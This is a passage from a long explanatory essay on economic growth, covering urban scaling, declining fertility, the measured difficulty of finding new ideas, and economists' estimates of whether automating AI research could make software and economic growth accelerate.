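*Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026) tested this on land area in 19 cities. Comparing the cities at one date gave an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7, which would suggest that cities become denser as they grow. But each city's own area grew roughly in proportion to its population over time, in some cases with a lasting change of pace.

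Both results can be true. A town might have 100,000 people on 50 square kilometres, and a city a million people on 250. The city has ten times the people on five times the land, which gives an exponent of 0.7. But if each place keeps its own density as it grows, its area doubles whenever its population does. The exponent of 0.7 then describes a lasting difference between the two places and doesn't predict how either will grow.

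For wages, the mismatch is in the other direction. Across 363 US metropolitan areas, the exponent stayed near 1.13 from 1969 to 2015, but within individual cities it averaged between 4 and 5. If a city's population grows by 1% a year and its total wages by 5%, the exponent measured over time is 5, even if the new residents contributed no more than anyone else. Bettencourt and colleagues had already pointed out in 2020 that exponents measured over time become very large when a quantity has a strong trend of its own.

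That defence of the scaling law is reasonable, but it weakens any attempt to explain progress with the law. Wages rose across the whole system of cities, while the advantage of large cities over small ones stayed about the same. In the formula, the rise appears in Y₀, as it did in Roman Britain. Other quantities follow no common path. Jules Depersin and Marc Barthelemy found in 2018 that traffic delays in each US city depended on that city's own history. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019) reports similar contradictions for output, household electricity and roads in Chinese cities.

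Even if size causes the whole gain, the effect on world growth is modest. With an exponent of 7/6, a city ten times as large produces 47% more per person. Output per person in the richest countries grows by 2% a year, so it rises that much in about 19 years. People also can't keep moving into larger cities forever. By Bettencourt's figures, most countries were no more than about 20% urban before the Industrial Revolution, and the United States is now almost 85% urban.

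Large cities could matter more if they raised the *rate* at which everyone's technology improves. Taken at face value, the exponent of 1.27 for patents implies that 100 million people would produce 86% more patents a year in ten cities of ten million than in a hundred cities of one million. Since ideas are nonrival, people elsewhere could use the results.

But the patent figures don't show that cities made their residents more inventive. When an inventor moves from a small town to a large city, the city gains patents and the town loses them, but the total number of inventions may not change. Arbesman and colleagues name a higher share of educated residents as another possible explanation for superlinear scaling. Bettencourt told Carroll that large cities particularly attract educated young adults and that this sorting may account for part of the effect, though he thinks people also learn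 from specialising and working with others. To separate sorting from learning, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after they move, because city totals combine the two effects.

### The average resident and the typical one

Every exponent here describes a city's total, and dividing that total by population gives only an average. Bettencourt says his theory doesn't predict socioeconomic differences inside a city, so the typical resident may gain more or less than 12%.

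Housing takes up part of the gain in income. In the model, the rent on a given piece of land rises with the square root of population, which is consistent with the measured exponents of 0.46 to 0.52. When a city's population doubles, land therefore costs 41% more per square metre. Each resident has 21% less of it, so rent per person rises by 12%, the same as income. This leaves residents with 12% more money for everything else, but they also face more crime and disease, which do not show up as losses in output.

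Bettencourt told Carroll that higher spending in large cities roughly cancels out higher earnings, and that people must therefore come for something else, mainly the chance of a better job or a more varied life. Some of that spending is a benefit, since people who earn more also buy more. But if the average resident's material gain is in doubt, someone who earns less than average and pays the same rent could easily be worse off.

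He expects inequality to be greater inside large cities, and his model suggests one reason. The gains from size depend on people being able to travel and meet across the whole city. If they stay in separate neighbourhoods, the exponent falls towards 1 and those gains disappear. A family in a poor district without good transport may live close to millions of people but deal with very few of them. He says such residents suffer the city's drawbacks without enjoying its benefits. He adds that cities have long eased this problem with public housing, shelters and other services that people can use without much money.

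Low incomes in a city don't prove that the city made people poor, because poor people also move there. According to Bettencourt, most residents surveyed in slums in developing countries say they live much better than they did in their villages. This is evidence of a benefit, but the surveys miss the people who left. In a small study of mobile-phone records in Kenya, he and his colleagues could tell from migrants' calls who would leave again. Migrants who mostly called other people in the city tended to settle, while those who kept calling their mothers went home.

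## Why the loop weakened

Moving people into cities doesn't increase the total population. For growth to keep speeding up as Kremer described, richer societies have to raise more children, and those children have to advance technology at an increasing rate. Neither has happened in rich countries for more than a century.

### Richer parents, fewer children

World population growth peaked at 2.3% a year in 1963 and had fallen below 1% by 2020, according to the current UN series cited in Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. This peak is slightly higher and earlier than the one in Roodman's figures. Growth slowed because fertility fell. The world fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates lasted throughout her childbearing years, was 5 in 1950 and is now 2.24, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025).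 A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself in the long run.

Malthus's theory could have explained slower population growth if people had been getting poorer, but they were getting richer. Davidson dates the break to about 1880, when people in the leading economies began to have fewer children as output rose.

The economists Oded Galor and David Weil explain this reversal through schooling. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) places their work among many models in which parents choose between having more children and giving each one more education. Children can learn all they need from their parents when technology barely changes, but when it changes quickly, educated workers adapt more easily, so schooling adds more to a child's future earnings. Parents who care about their children's prospects then spend more on each child and have fewer children.

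Suppose parents devote 40% of their time to children, and a child without schooling takes up 10%. They can raise four. If schooling adds another 10% per child, they can raise only two. Higher wages don't change this, because raising children takes time, and parents with higher wages give up more pay for each hour away from work. In Ashraf and Galor's Malthusian model, each child instead requires a fixed amount of goods, so higher pay does let parents raise more children. In Galor and Weil's account, the loop between population and technology weakens itself, because a larger population speeds up technological progress, faster progress makes schooling more valuable, and parents respond by having fewer children.

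Women's paid work is another explanation. Northwestern Europeans married late and had relatively few children long before 1880. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry, quoted in Scott Alexander's essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), links this to the paid work young women could do before marriage.

These accounts fit the first countries to industrialise better than they fit the recent decline. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, find that the recent fall has been steepest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. They split fertility in 236 countries into a part shared worldwide and a trend specific to each country. The shared part peaked in 1978. The national trends are downward in 219 countries, and none has levelled off. Income, housing costs, childcare, women's education and urbanisation do not explain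 this pattern, so they conjecture that the cause is "modernity itself", meaning that life organised around large institutions and formal credentials makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

They add that, because children come in whole numbers, small changes in people's plans can change the average a lot. Imagine 100 women, of whom 10 have no children, 20 have one, 50 have two and 20 have three. The average is 1.8. If everyone with three had stopped at two, and 30 of those with two had stopped at one, it would be 1.3. "Modernity" is vague enough to fit almost any decline, and the two economists admit they settled on it partly by ruling out other explanations. But they have a good case against the idea that people simply can't afford children. Singapore is rich and spends heavily on incentives for parents, yet Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below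 the replacement rate for the first time* that its fertility rate fell to 0.87 in 2025.

### How soon the population might shrink

The UN has repeatedly lowered its population forecasts. In 2019 it projected that the world would have 10.9 billion people in 2100 and still be growing. The 2022 revision put the peak at 10.4 billion in 2086, and the 2024 revision put it at just under 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024). After that the UN (2024) expects a slow decline to 10.2 billion by 2100. The 2024 revision is still the latest, and Engelman (2026), in *Demographic and Contraceptive Research, Technology, and Education to Support Sustainable Population Dynamics*, expects the next in mid-2027.

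Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick think the decline will come much sooner. They estimate that world fertility has probably already fallen below replacement, which they put at about 2.2 because more children die young in poor countries. Population would then peak at about 9 billion around 2056. Aris recounts that 37 countries recently recorded 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%.

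That is a serious error, though it covers only countries with recent birth records. Engelman notes that India last held a census in 2011 and Nigeria in 2006–07, so nobody knows exactly how many people live there now. The date of the population peak is uncertain by decades, but no major projection shows the population growth rate rising again.

### Growth when ideas get harder to find

Even a growing population might not speed up technology. Jones's version of the ideas production function shows why. Let R be the number of researchers and A the level of technology, and suppose that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas:

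dA/dt = g·R·A^φ

As before, φ describes how existing technology affects the search for more. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of improvement:

growth rate of A = g·R / A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, the bottom of this fraction rises as technology improves. The growth rate can stay constant only if the top and the bottom grow equally fast. The number of researchers grows at some rate n, and A^(1−φ) grows at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A. Setting these equal gives

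growth rate of A = n / (1 − φ)

If technology grows faster than this for a while, the bottom of the fraction outgrows the top, and progress slows until both grow at the same rate. With φ at −2 and the number of researchers increasing by 1% a year, technology's long-run growth rate is 1%/3, or a third of a percent a year. At that rate, technology takes about 210 years to double.

Doubling the research workforce once, and then letting it grow at 1% as before, speeds up progress for a time and eventually leaves technology 26% better than it would have been. But the long-run growth rate is still a third of a percent, because it depends on the workforce's growth rate rather than its size.

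#### Measuring research productivity

The best-known attempt to test whether φ is below 1 is a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They divided a technology's yearly percentage improvement by the number of researchers working on it. To count researchers, they divided research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so that a rise in pay wouldn't look like a rise in effort. If φ were 1, the ratio of improvement to researchers would stay constant, and more researchers would mean faster growth.

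The ratio fell almost everywhere the team looked. Jones (2021) recounts in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that chip density grew by a steady 35% a year from the early 1970s, even as research effort rose 18-fold. In the US economy as a whole, the number of researchers has risen many times over since the 1930s, while productivity growth has held steady or fallen. The team also found that the ratio fell for research on crop yields and on deaths from cancer and heart disease, and in data on individual companies.

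The next table converts some of these results into values of φ, assuming that twice as many researchers do twice as much.

| Field | Estimated φ | Research effort needed to keep the same growth rate after technology doubles | Long-run growth if researchers increase by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.8 | 1.15 times as much | 5% |
| US economy | −2 | 8 times as much | 0.33% |
| Corn and soybeans | −5 to −6 | 64 to 128 times as much | 0.14–0.17% |

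Chips are the easiest field in the table by this measure, although Moore's law is the usual example of ideas getting harder to find. Chip density rose by a factor of millions, far more than the research effort behind it. With φ at 0.8, a chip researcher today adds more transistors in absolute terms than one in 1971, but a smaller percentage improvement. In the economy as a whole, φ is below zero, so absolute improvements have become harder too.

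One possible reason is that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. Clancy (2021) notes that research teams have been growing, perhaps because each problem now requires more knowledge than one person has.

#### What the measurements might miss

Jones raises several doubts about the data. Official figures probably undercount research, since they usually leave out work such as starting a new company. He is also unsure how much German, Japanese or Chinese research should count towards American progress. If early research was more likely to go unrecorded, some of the apparent rise in effort only reflects better record-keeping. This could matter a lot for the economy-wide figures, but it is unlikely to explain the chip figures, because unrecorded chip research in the early 1970s would have to have been about 17 times the recorded amount.

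Some growth theorists accept the national figures but interpret them differently. In their models, a growing economy has more kinds of products, so the number of researchers per product can stay the same while each product improves at a steady rate. Bloom and colleagues studied individual technologies partly to test this idea, and the declines they found in research productivity for chips and crops are evidence against it. Studies of existing products like these can't measure how much value entirely new products add.

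Researchers may also duplicate one another's work. If doubling their number yields only 68% more ideas as a result, duplication explains part of the fall in productivity, and the estimate for φ rises from about −2 to −1. But extra researchers also contribute less in that case, so increasing their number by 1% a year still produces long-run growth of only 0.375%. Duplication therefore affects the forecast of slow growth less than it affects the estimate for φ.

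### Why growth has not slowed to a third of a percent

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950, six times the rate in the example. Jones attributes most of the difference to changes that can't continue forever. His rough breakdown follows.

| Source of growth in US income per person since 1950 | Percentage points per year |
|---|---|
| More years of education | 0.5 |
| Larger share of the population in work | 0.2 |
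| Less misallocation, such as discrimination that kept people out of suitable jobs | 0.3 |
| Larger share of the workforce in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

The share of life spent in school and the share of people working in research cannot rise beyond 100%. As these shares level off, only the last 0.3 points remain. Kremer's estimates of φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5 imply 2% growth from the same 1% increase in population, because he attributed all modern technological progress to the number of people.

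Jones calls his breakdown a back-of-the-envelope calculation. He assumes that technology rises with the cube root of the number of researchers, then calculates how fast the research share must have grown to explain the remaining growth. The 0.3 points for misallocation are also tentative, since another study found that allocation within US manufacturing had worsened. But parts of the slowdown are visible in better data. Years of schooling have levelled off for recent American generations. US research employment grew by 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003 and by 2.1% a year from then until 2018. When China, Russia and the other advanced economies are included, research employment grew almost as fast after 2003 (3.0% a year) as it did from 1991 to 2003 (3.2%). How much this helps depends on how many of China's new researchers were extending technology rather than catching up with what already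 existed.

### Progress with a shrinking population

If the number of researchers stops growing, the formula gives a long-run growth rate of zero, but technology never stops improving. With φ at −2, it rises roughly with the cube root of time, so living standards can still eventually pass any given level. The outlook is much worse if the population shrinks.

Jones supposes that everyone contributes to invention and that the population falls by 1% a year. All future research then adds up to only what today's population would do in 100 years. If φ is 1 and technology now grows by 1% a year, that research multiplies technology by about 2.7. If φ is −2, the cube of technology rises in proportion to research. At today's pace the cube gains 3% of its current value each year, so 100 years of research raises it from 1 to 4, and technology itself from 1 to the cube root of 4, or 1.59. Income per person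 would then level off about 60% above today's level, while the population shrank towards zero. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result.

The two outcomes depend on a small difference in fertility, one that has no special significance to a family. In rich countries with low child mortality, an average of 2.2 children per woman is enough for endless growth in both population and living standards, whereas 1.9 leads to stagnation. Jones also finds that even a government that cared about future generations could fail to escape stagnation if it waited too long to act.

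A smaller population would at first have more of the existing buildings and machines per person. But Jones notes that capital wears out at 3 to 5% a year or more, much faster than the population would plausibly shrink, so this gives no lasting growth. Land and minerals last longer, but having more of them per person wouldn't necessarily make people rich.

The result also assumes that the decline goes on forever. If groups with large families keep their customs, they will make up a growing share of the population and could eventually reverse the decline. Fertility among ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, for example, has exceeded seven children per woman in recent decades. Jones mentions this possibility but leaves it out of the model. His calculation is better read as a warning about sustained decline than as a forecast for a particular century.

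#### Where more researchers could come from

The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or between one and two for every thousand people, so Jones sees plenty of room for more, even with a falling population. The United States, Western Europe and Japan together have about a billion people, and China and India each have more than that. As education and opportunity spread, the world could have three or even seven times as many researchers. If technology rises as the cube root of their number, having three times as many would eventually raise incomes by 44%, and having seven times as many would raise them by 91%. Jones estimates that getting halfway there within a century could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to yearly growth.

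Women are another large source of missing talent. They made up less than 3% of US inventors in 1976 and less than 12% in 2016, according to work by Jean-Félix Brouillette that Jones cites. Brouillette estimates that removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to US growth over the next century. Children from poor neighbourhoods are also less likely to become inventors than equally able children who grow up around people in inventive careers.

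These gains are temporary in principle, but they could last a very long time. If the share of the world's people who do research grew by 2% a year, it would take more than two centuries to reach one in ten. The number of researchers could keep growing well after the population peaks, if societies are willing to pay for them and the newcomers are as productive as existing researchers.

Longer education is less promising. If each extra year of study makes a researcher 5% more productive, that is a one-time gain. For education to replace population growth permanently, each generation would have to learn faster in proportion to its parents' skills, so that a child whose parents were twice as skilled would learn twice as much in an hour. Jones finds essentially no evidence for this. AI could have a larger effect, because machines that did research would add researchers without anyone having to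 raise or educate a child.

### A cancelled singularity

The best-known popular account of the broken loop is Alexander's essay "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled", which grew out of a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Alexander plots how long the world economy took to double at different points in history. The doubling times shrink along a nearly straight line until around 1960, when they stop shrinking. If the line had continued, growth would have become infinite in the early 21st century.

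He argues that the loop weakened because more output stopped leading to more people. Industrial societies put their extra income into machines instead of more children. Machines let each person produce more, but "tractors can't invent things". On this view, the Industrial Revolution may not have been a sudden leap in technology. As in Kremer's fuller model, incomes rose because the economy had begun to grow faster than the population could.

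Alexander calls the essay very speculative. The straight line is weaker evidence than it looks, because his time axis counts years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which favours a singularity near that date. He says a similar pattern appears when he plots doubling times against the size of the economy, but that plot doesn't single out a date. He also allows the projected date to vary by a century or two, which for a forecaster in 1800 would be most of the time left before the singularity.

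Alexander's forecast of steady growth also needs a correction. He expects growth to stay constant if the population does, which requires φ to be 1. If ideas are getting harder to find, a constant number of researchers produces ever slower growth. He mentions that a rising share of people do research and that discoveries have become harder, but these two changes matter more in Jones's account than in his. The two dates for the break, 1880 and 1960, are easier to reconcile, because Davidson's 1880 refers to the leading economies and births in the rest of the world fell later.

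### What steady growth leaves open

The same research equation can produce both accelerating and steady growth, so the steady growth of the past 150 years does not necessarily count against theories in which growth speeds up. In the earlier Malthusian example with φ at 0, a 26% improvement in technology doubled the population, and technology then grew 1.59 times as fast. If higher output no longer leads to more people, the number of researchers stays the same, and technology grows only 0.79 times as fast after the same improvement. If the number of researchers rises at a steady rate for other reasons, growth settles at a steady rate.

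Jones's estimate of φ makes the earlier acceleration harder to explain. With Kremer's exponent of one-third for land, growth in a Malthusian economy accelerates only if φ is above −2, and Jones's estimate is about −2. Either ideas were easier to find in the past, or land's exponent was below one-third, as Kremer suspected. With an exponent of one-fifth, each doubling of population would raise the growth rate by about a third.

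After 1880, extra output no longer produced extra researchers, so data from that period can't show what would happen if it did so again. Davidson argues that AI could restore the link, with higher output paying for more AI systems that produce more ideas. He found that economists in a survey expected average world income to grow by about 2.1% a year until 2100, and all of them thought it 90% likely that growth would average less than 5%. But the survey gave them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and didn't mention advanced AI. Their answers are a reasonable forecast for a world in which people do the research. Whether growth could speed up again depends on how much of that work machines can take over, and on whether the machines can multiply faster than ideas get harder to find.

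## Can AI researchers restart the loop?

In Kremer's model, higher output supported more people, some of whom invented things. People in rich countries no longer have more children when their incomes rise, but companies can use extra income to buy more computers. If the software on those computers can do research, higher output again leads to more research. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), Davidson's 2021 report gave a probability of more than 30% that human-level AI would arrive in time for growth to reach 30% a year by 2100.

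Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a single company could run about 20 million AI researchers, at least twice the number of full-time human researchers in the world. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and an AI system produces about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. The true number of AI researchers could be ten times higher or lower, and the calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

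### Software, chips and the whole economy

AI can feed back into its own improvement by a short route or by longer ones. On the short route, AI systems write better software for their successors, which run on chips the developer already owns. If this alone keeps progress speeding up, researchers call it a software intelligence explosion. A longer route goes through chip design, where each improvement has to wait for factories to produce the new chips. The longest goes through the whole economy, where AI raises output and part of the extra output pays for more chips, power stations and factories.

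Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself once AI does all the research: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Chip production has the best odds even though it is the slowest loop.

### The arithmetic of self-improving software

The key quantity is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, technology eventually grows by r percent a year, so Jones's estimates from the last section imply that r is about 5 for computer chips, a third for the US economy and a sixth or a seventh for corn and soybeans.

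Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, their number of chips stays fixed, r is 2, and the software takes 12 months to become twice as efficient. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. With r at 2, one more doubling of efficiency requires cumulative effort to rise by a factor of 2^(1/2), or 1.41. Each doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes 1.41/2, or 0.71, times as long. In general,

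length of each doubling compared with the last = 2^(1/r − 1)

The doublings take 12 months, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 12/(1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. If r is 0.5 instead, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last. With only twice as many researchers to do it, each takes twice as long, so the doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months. The software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months.

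This calculation assumes that AI can do every part of the research, that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and that they don't need more chips for their experiments. It also assumes that no step, such as training a new model, takes a fixed amount of time, and that r stays the same. The last assumption must eventually fail, because physical limits will push r below 1. Nobody knows how far software could improve before then.

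### Estimating r

To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the effort behind it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2024 estimate that software efficiency tripled each year, meaning that training a model of a given ability took a third of the computing power it had taken the year before. The staff of leading AI companies and their computing power for experiments also roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1, the border between speeding up and slowing down.

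The result depends heavily on the efficiency estimate used. Other estimates range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of developing a model. If research effort tripled annually, those figures would imply an r of 0.37 and 2.1, respectively.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates for several kinds of AI and adds a new one, mainly about the cost of running a model. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula above.

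| Technology | Central estimate of r | Range | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
| AI efficiency (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |
| Computer vision, first study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Computer vision, second study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. That estimate and the second one for computer vision come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field. If they defined a field too narrowly, they missed contributors from neighbouring fields.

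Chan and colleagues explain why the true r could be lower. Computing power grew rapidly in the same years as the software improved, and some inventions help only when there is a lot of computing power. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves big models much more than small ones. Such inventions would help less if the number of chips were fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools, and including these would raise r.

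Using Ho and Whitfill's figures, Chan and colleagues calculate that after about 17 months of full automation, software would be improving ten times as fast as it is today. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This result depends both on r and on how output grows with the number of researchers. In the underlying estimates, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by about 2.6, as if they made one another more productive. If doubling their number only doubled their output, with r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

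Twice as many AI researchers might even do less than twice as much, since copies of one system are likely to try similar things. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study of natural scientists from 1980 to 2025 in which those who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by about 5%. A company could tell its AI researchers to pursue different approaches. Partly separated groups did better in Derex and Boyd's experiment, but nobody has measured how well this works with millions of AI researchers.

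The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the idea of an intelligence explosion partly because ideas get harder to find. But r already includes this effect, and it is about 5 even for computer chips, the usual example of ideas getting harder to find. Diminishing returns rule out an explosion only if they push r below 1. Thorstad's objection is stronger as a warning against assuming that r will stay where it was. Tadepalli notes that AI researchers have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

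### Why the slower loops need less

An r of one third, Jones's figure for the US economy, would be too low to sustain a software loop, but it could still be enough to sustain a loop through the whole economy.

Suppose machines do all the work, including research and building more machines. If technology stood still and nothing was scarce, the machines would copy themselves at a steady rate and output would grow exponentially. Technological progress speeds up the copying by making each machine more productive. Limited land and minerals slow it down, because more machines have to share them. When the number of machines and the research they do both double, technology improves by r doublings. If r is a third, this raises output per machine by 26%. If fixed resources have an exponent of one-fifth in production, sharing them lowers output per machine by a fifth of a doubling, or 13%. Together,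 the two effects raise output per machine by about 10%, so the growth rate rises by about 10% every time the number of machines doubles.

Progress accelerates if r exceeds the exponent on fixed resources. The same condition applied to Kremer's Malthusian economy, where the fixed resource was land. In the software loop, the fixed resource is the stock of chips, which all the AI researchers share, and r has to exceed 1.

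Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion in their review of growth models. Full automation of production raises growth dramatically even without automated research, while automated research alone may not be enough to do so. The loops also reinforce one another. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, growth accelerates if the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops add up to more than 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade on its own, but with economic loops that add 0.4, it could sustain acceleration.

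### Work that AI cannot do

All of this assumes full automation. In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones asked what happens if AI can do most but not all of the work needed to produce goods and ideas. As Bazzichi and colleagues summarise the result, AI could in principle lead to a singularity, but the parts of the economy that are hard to improve keep growth within bounds.

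If AI can do 90 hours of a 100-hour research project, the project still takes ten hours even when the AI is infinitely fast. That makes the project ten times faster, and further improvements in AI make no difference unless it can take over some of the remaining ten hours.

Charles Jones calls such tasks weak links. An extreme example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, no matter how well its other parts worked. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) asks whether anyone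 who had foreseen this increase in computing power in 1970 would have predicted that the US economy would keep growing at 2%.

Jones nevertheless considers it "distinctly possible" that AI will make growth accelerate. He expects this to take a long time because nearly all the weak links must be removed first. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) support this view with US history, finding that machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. When discussing the work, they attributed about half of past growth to automation (Markus' Academy, *Past Automation and Future AI*, 2026).

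Their forecasts depend on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes an early version in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, where every task improves as computing did under Moore's law, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, predicts growth of at least 30% by then because he or she expects automation to happen earlier than Jones assumes.

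In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) present a model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks, as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In the 100-hour project, suppose AI takes over half of the remaining human work every year. People have ten hours of work left in the first year, five in the second and two and a half in the third, so the project can go twice as fast every year even though people always do some of it.

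In one simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the formula reaches infinity within six years. That figure is less informative than it sounds, because the simulation begins with the step that Jones expects to take longest. The two sides agree on most of the mathematics but disagree about whether the last tasks will be automated as slowly as tasks were in the past. US history can't settle that, because earlier machines never took over work by learning to do research.

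### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Many models of the software loop treat AI researchers as interchangeable, so that enough weak ones could replace a strong one. Tadepalli disagrees, arguing that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

He therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power can do on tasks that AI can perform. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. If only efficiency improves, more AI researchers can run on the same chips, but the tasks that only people can do still limit progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and Tadepalli calculates a separate r for each.

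Tadepalli's r for efficiency, 1.07 in the table above, is the yearly growth in efficiency (about 0.92 in logarithmic terms) divided by that of the research workforce (0.86). For capability, he uses tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Since 2023, this length has doubled every 131 days for the best systems. Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the working hours that only people could do before. This gives an r for capability of 3.45.

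The second figure depends on how well progress on some tasks can make up for a lack of progress on others. If it couldn't make up for any, the figure would drop to about 1.35, still above 1. A more serious weakness is the assumption that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. Choosing which experiment to run may not take long, but people might still have to do it long after AI can write code for days.

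Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Both kinds of progress were fast enough in 49% of them. Only efficiency was too slow in 37%, and only capability in 7%. He cautions that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are so uncertain and come from past AI development. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the likelier obstacle. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Better measurements of how quickly AI is getting cheaper to run would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than anything else he considers.

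### Experiments, training runs and trials

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, and final training runs used only 10%. If the number of AI researchers doubles while the number of chips stays fixed, each has half as much computing power for testing ideas.

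More efficient software helps only if small experiments remain informative. Suppose a useful experiment always takes 1% of the computing power of a full training run. A company with enough computing power for nine full runs a year could use it for 900 experiments instead. Better algorithms wouldn't change that number, because they improve the full run and the experiment equally. A million AI researchers would then share 900 experiments a year. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that this limit would prevent a software explosion. However, if researchers can learn enough from experiments of a fixed size, each gain in efficiency lets them run more. People already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and AI researchers might find better ways to do so. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether research labour can replace experiments and got inconclusive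 results, so this objection remains open.

Data could also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress past 2028. AI companies increasingly train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. This approach works well in mathematics and programming. It also suits much AI research, where a program can measure whether a change made training faster. Chan and colleagues expect it to work less well in biology, where feedback comes slowly from the physical world.

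The doubling formula ignores another limit, which is the time it takes to go round the loop. Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4 and the third 2.6, which is less time than such a training run takes.

Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if each round takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, so growth can't reach infinity by a fixed date, however much each round achieves. Shorter rounds would allow this only if they shrank so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite time, as the doubling times of a hyperbola do. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the rounds could shrink towards zero, and expects growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity.

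His argument is convincing about the singularity but less reassuring about speed. If every round took three months and squared the size of the AI workforce, two researchers would become 65,536 within a year. Companies can also improve a model between full training runs, and more efficient training lets them reach a given ability sooner. No one knows how far either method can go.

Outside software, many experiments involve cells, patients or machines. In a paper on AI in research, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), not to be confused with Charles Jones, argues that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. If a drug takes four years to design and six to test on patients, and AI cuts the design time to a day, development still takes about six years, so it goes only 1.7 times as fast. AI could improve the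 choice of drugs to test, so that fewer trials fail, but a trial that measures five-year survival still has to follow patients for five years.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore think acceleration is more likely to be narrow at first. AI could improve rapidly at writing software, proving theorems and other work that a computer can check, while the wider economy changes much more slowly. That would meet the condition for a software explosion without producing explosive growth as Davidson defined it.

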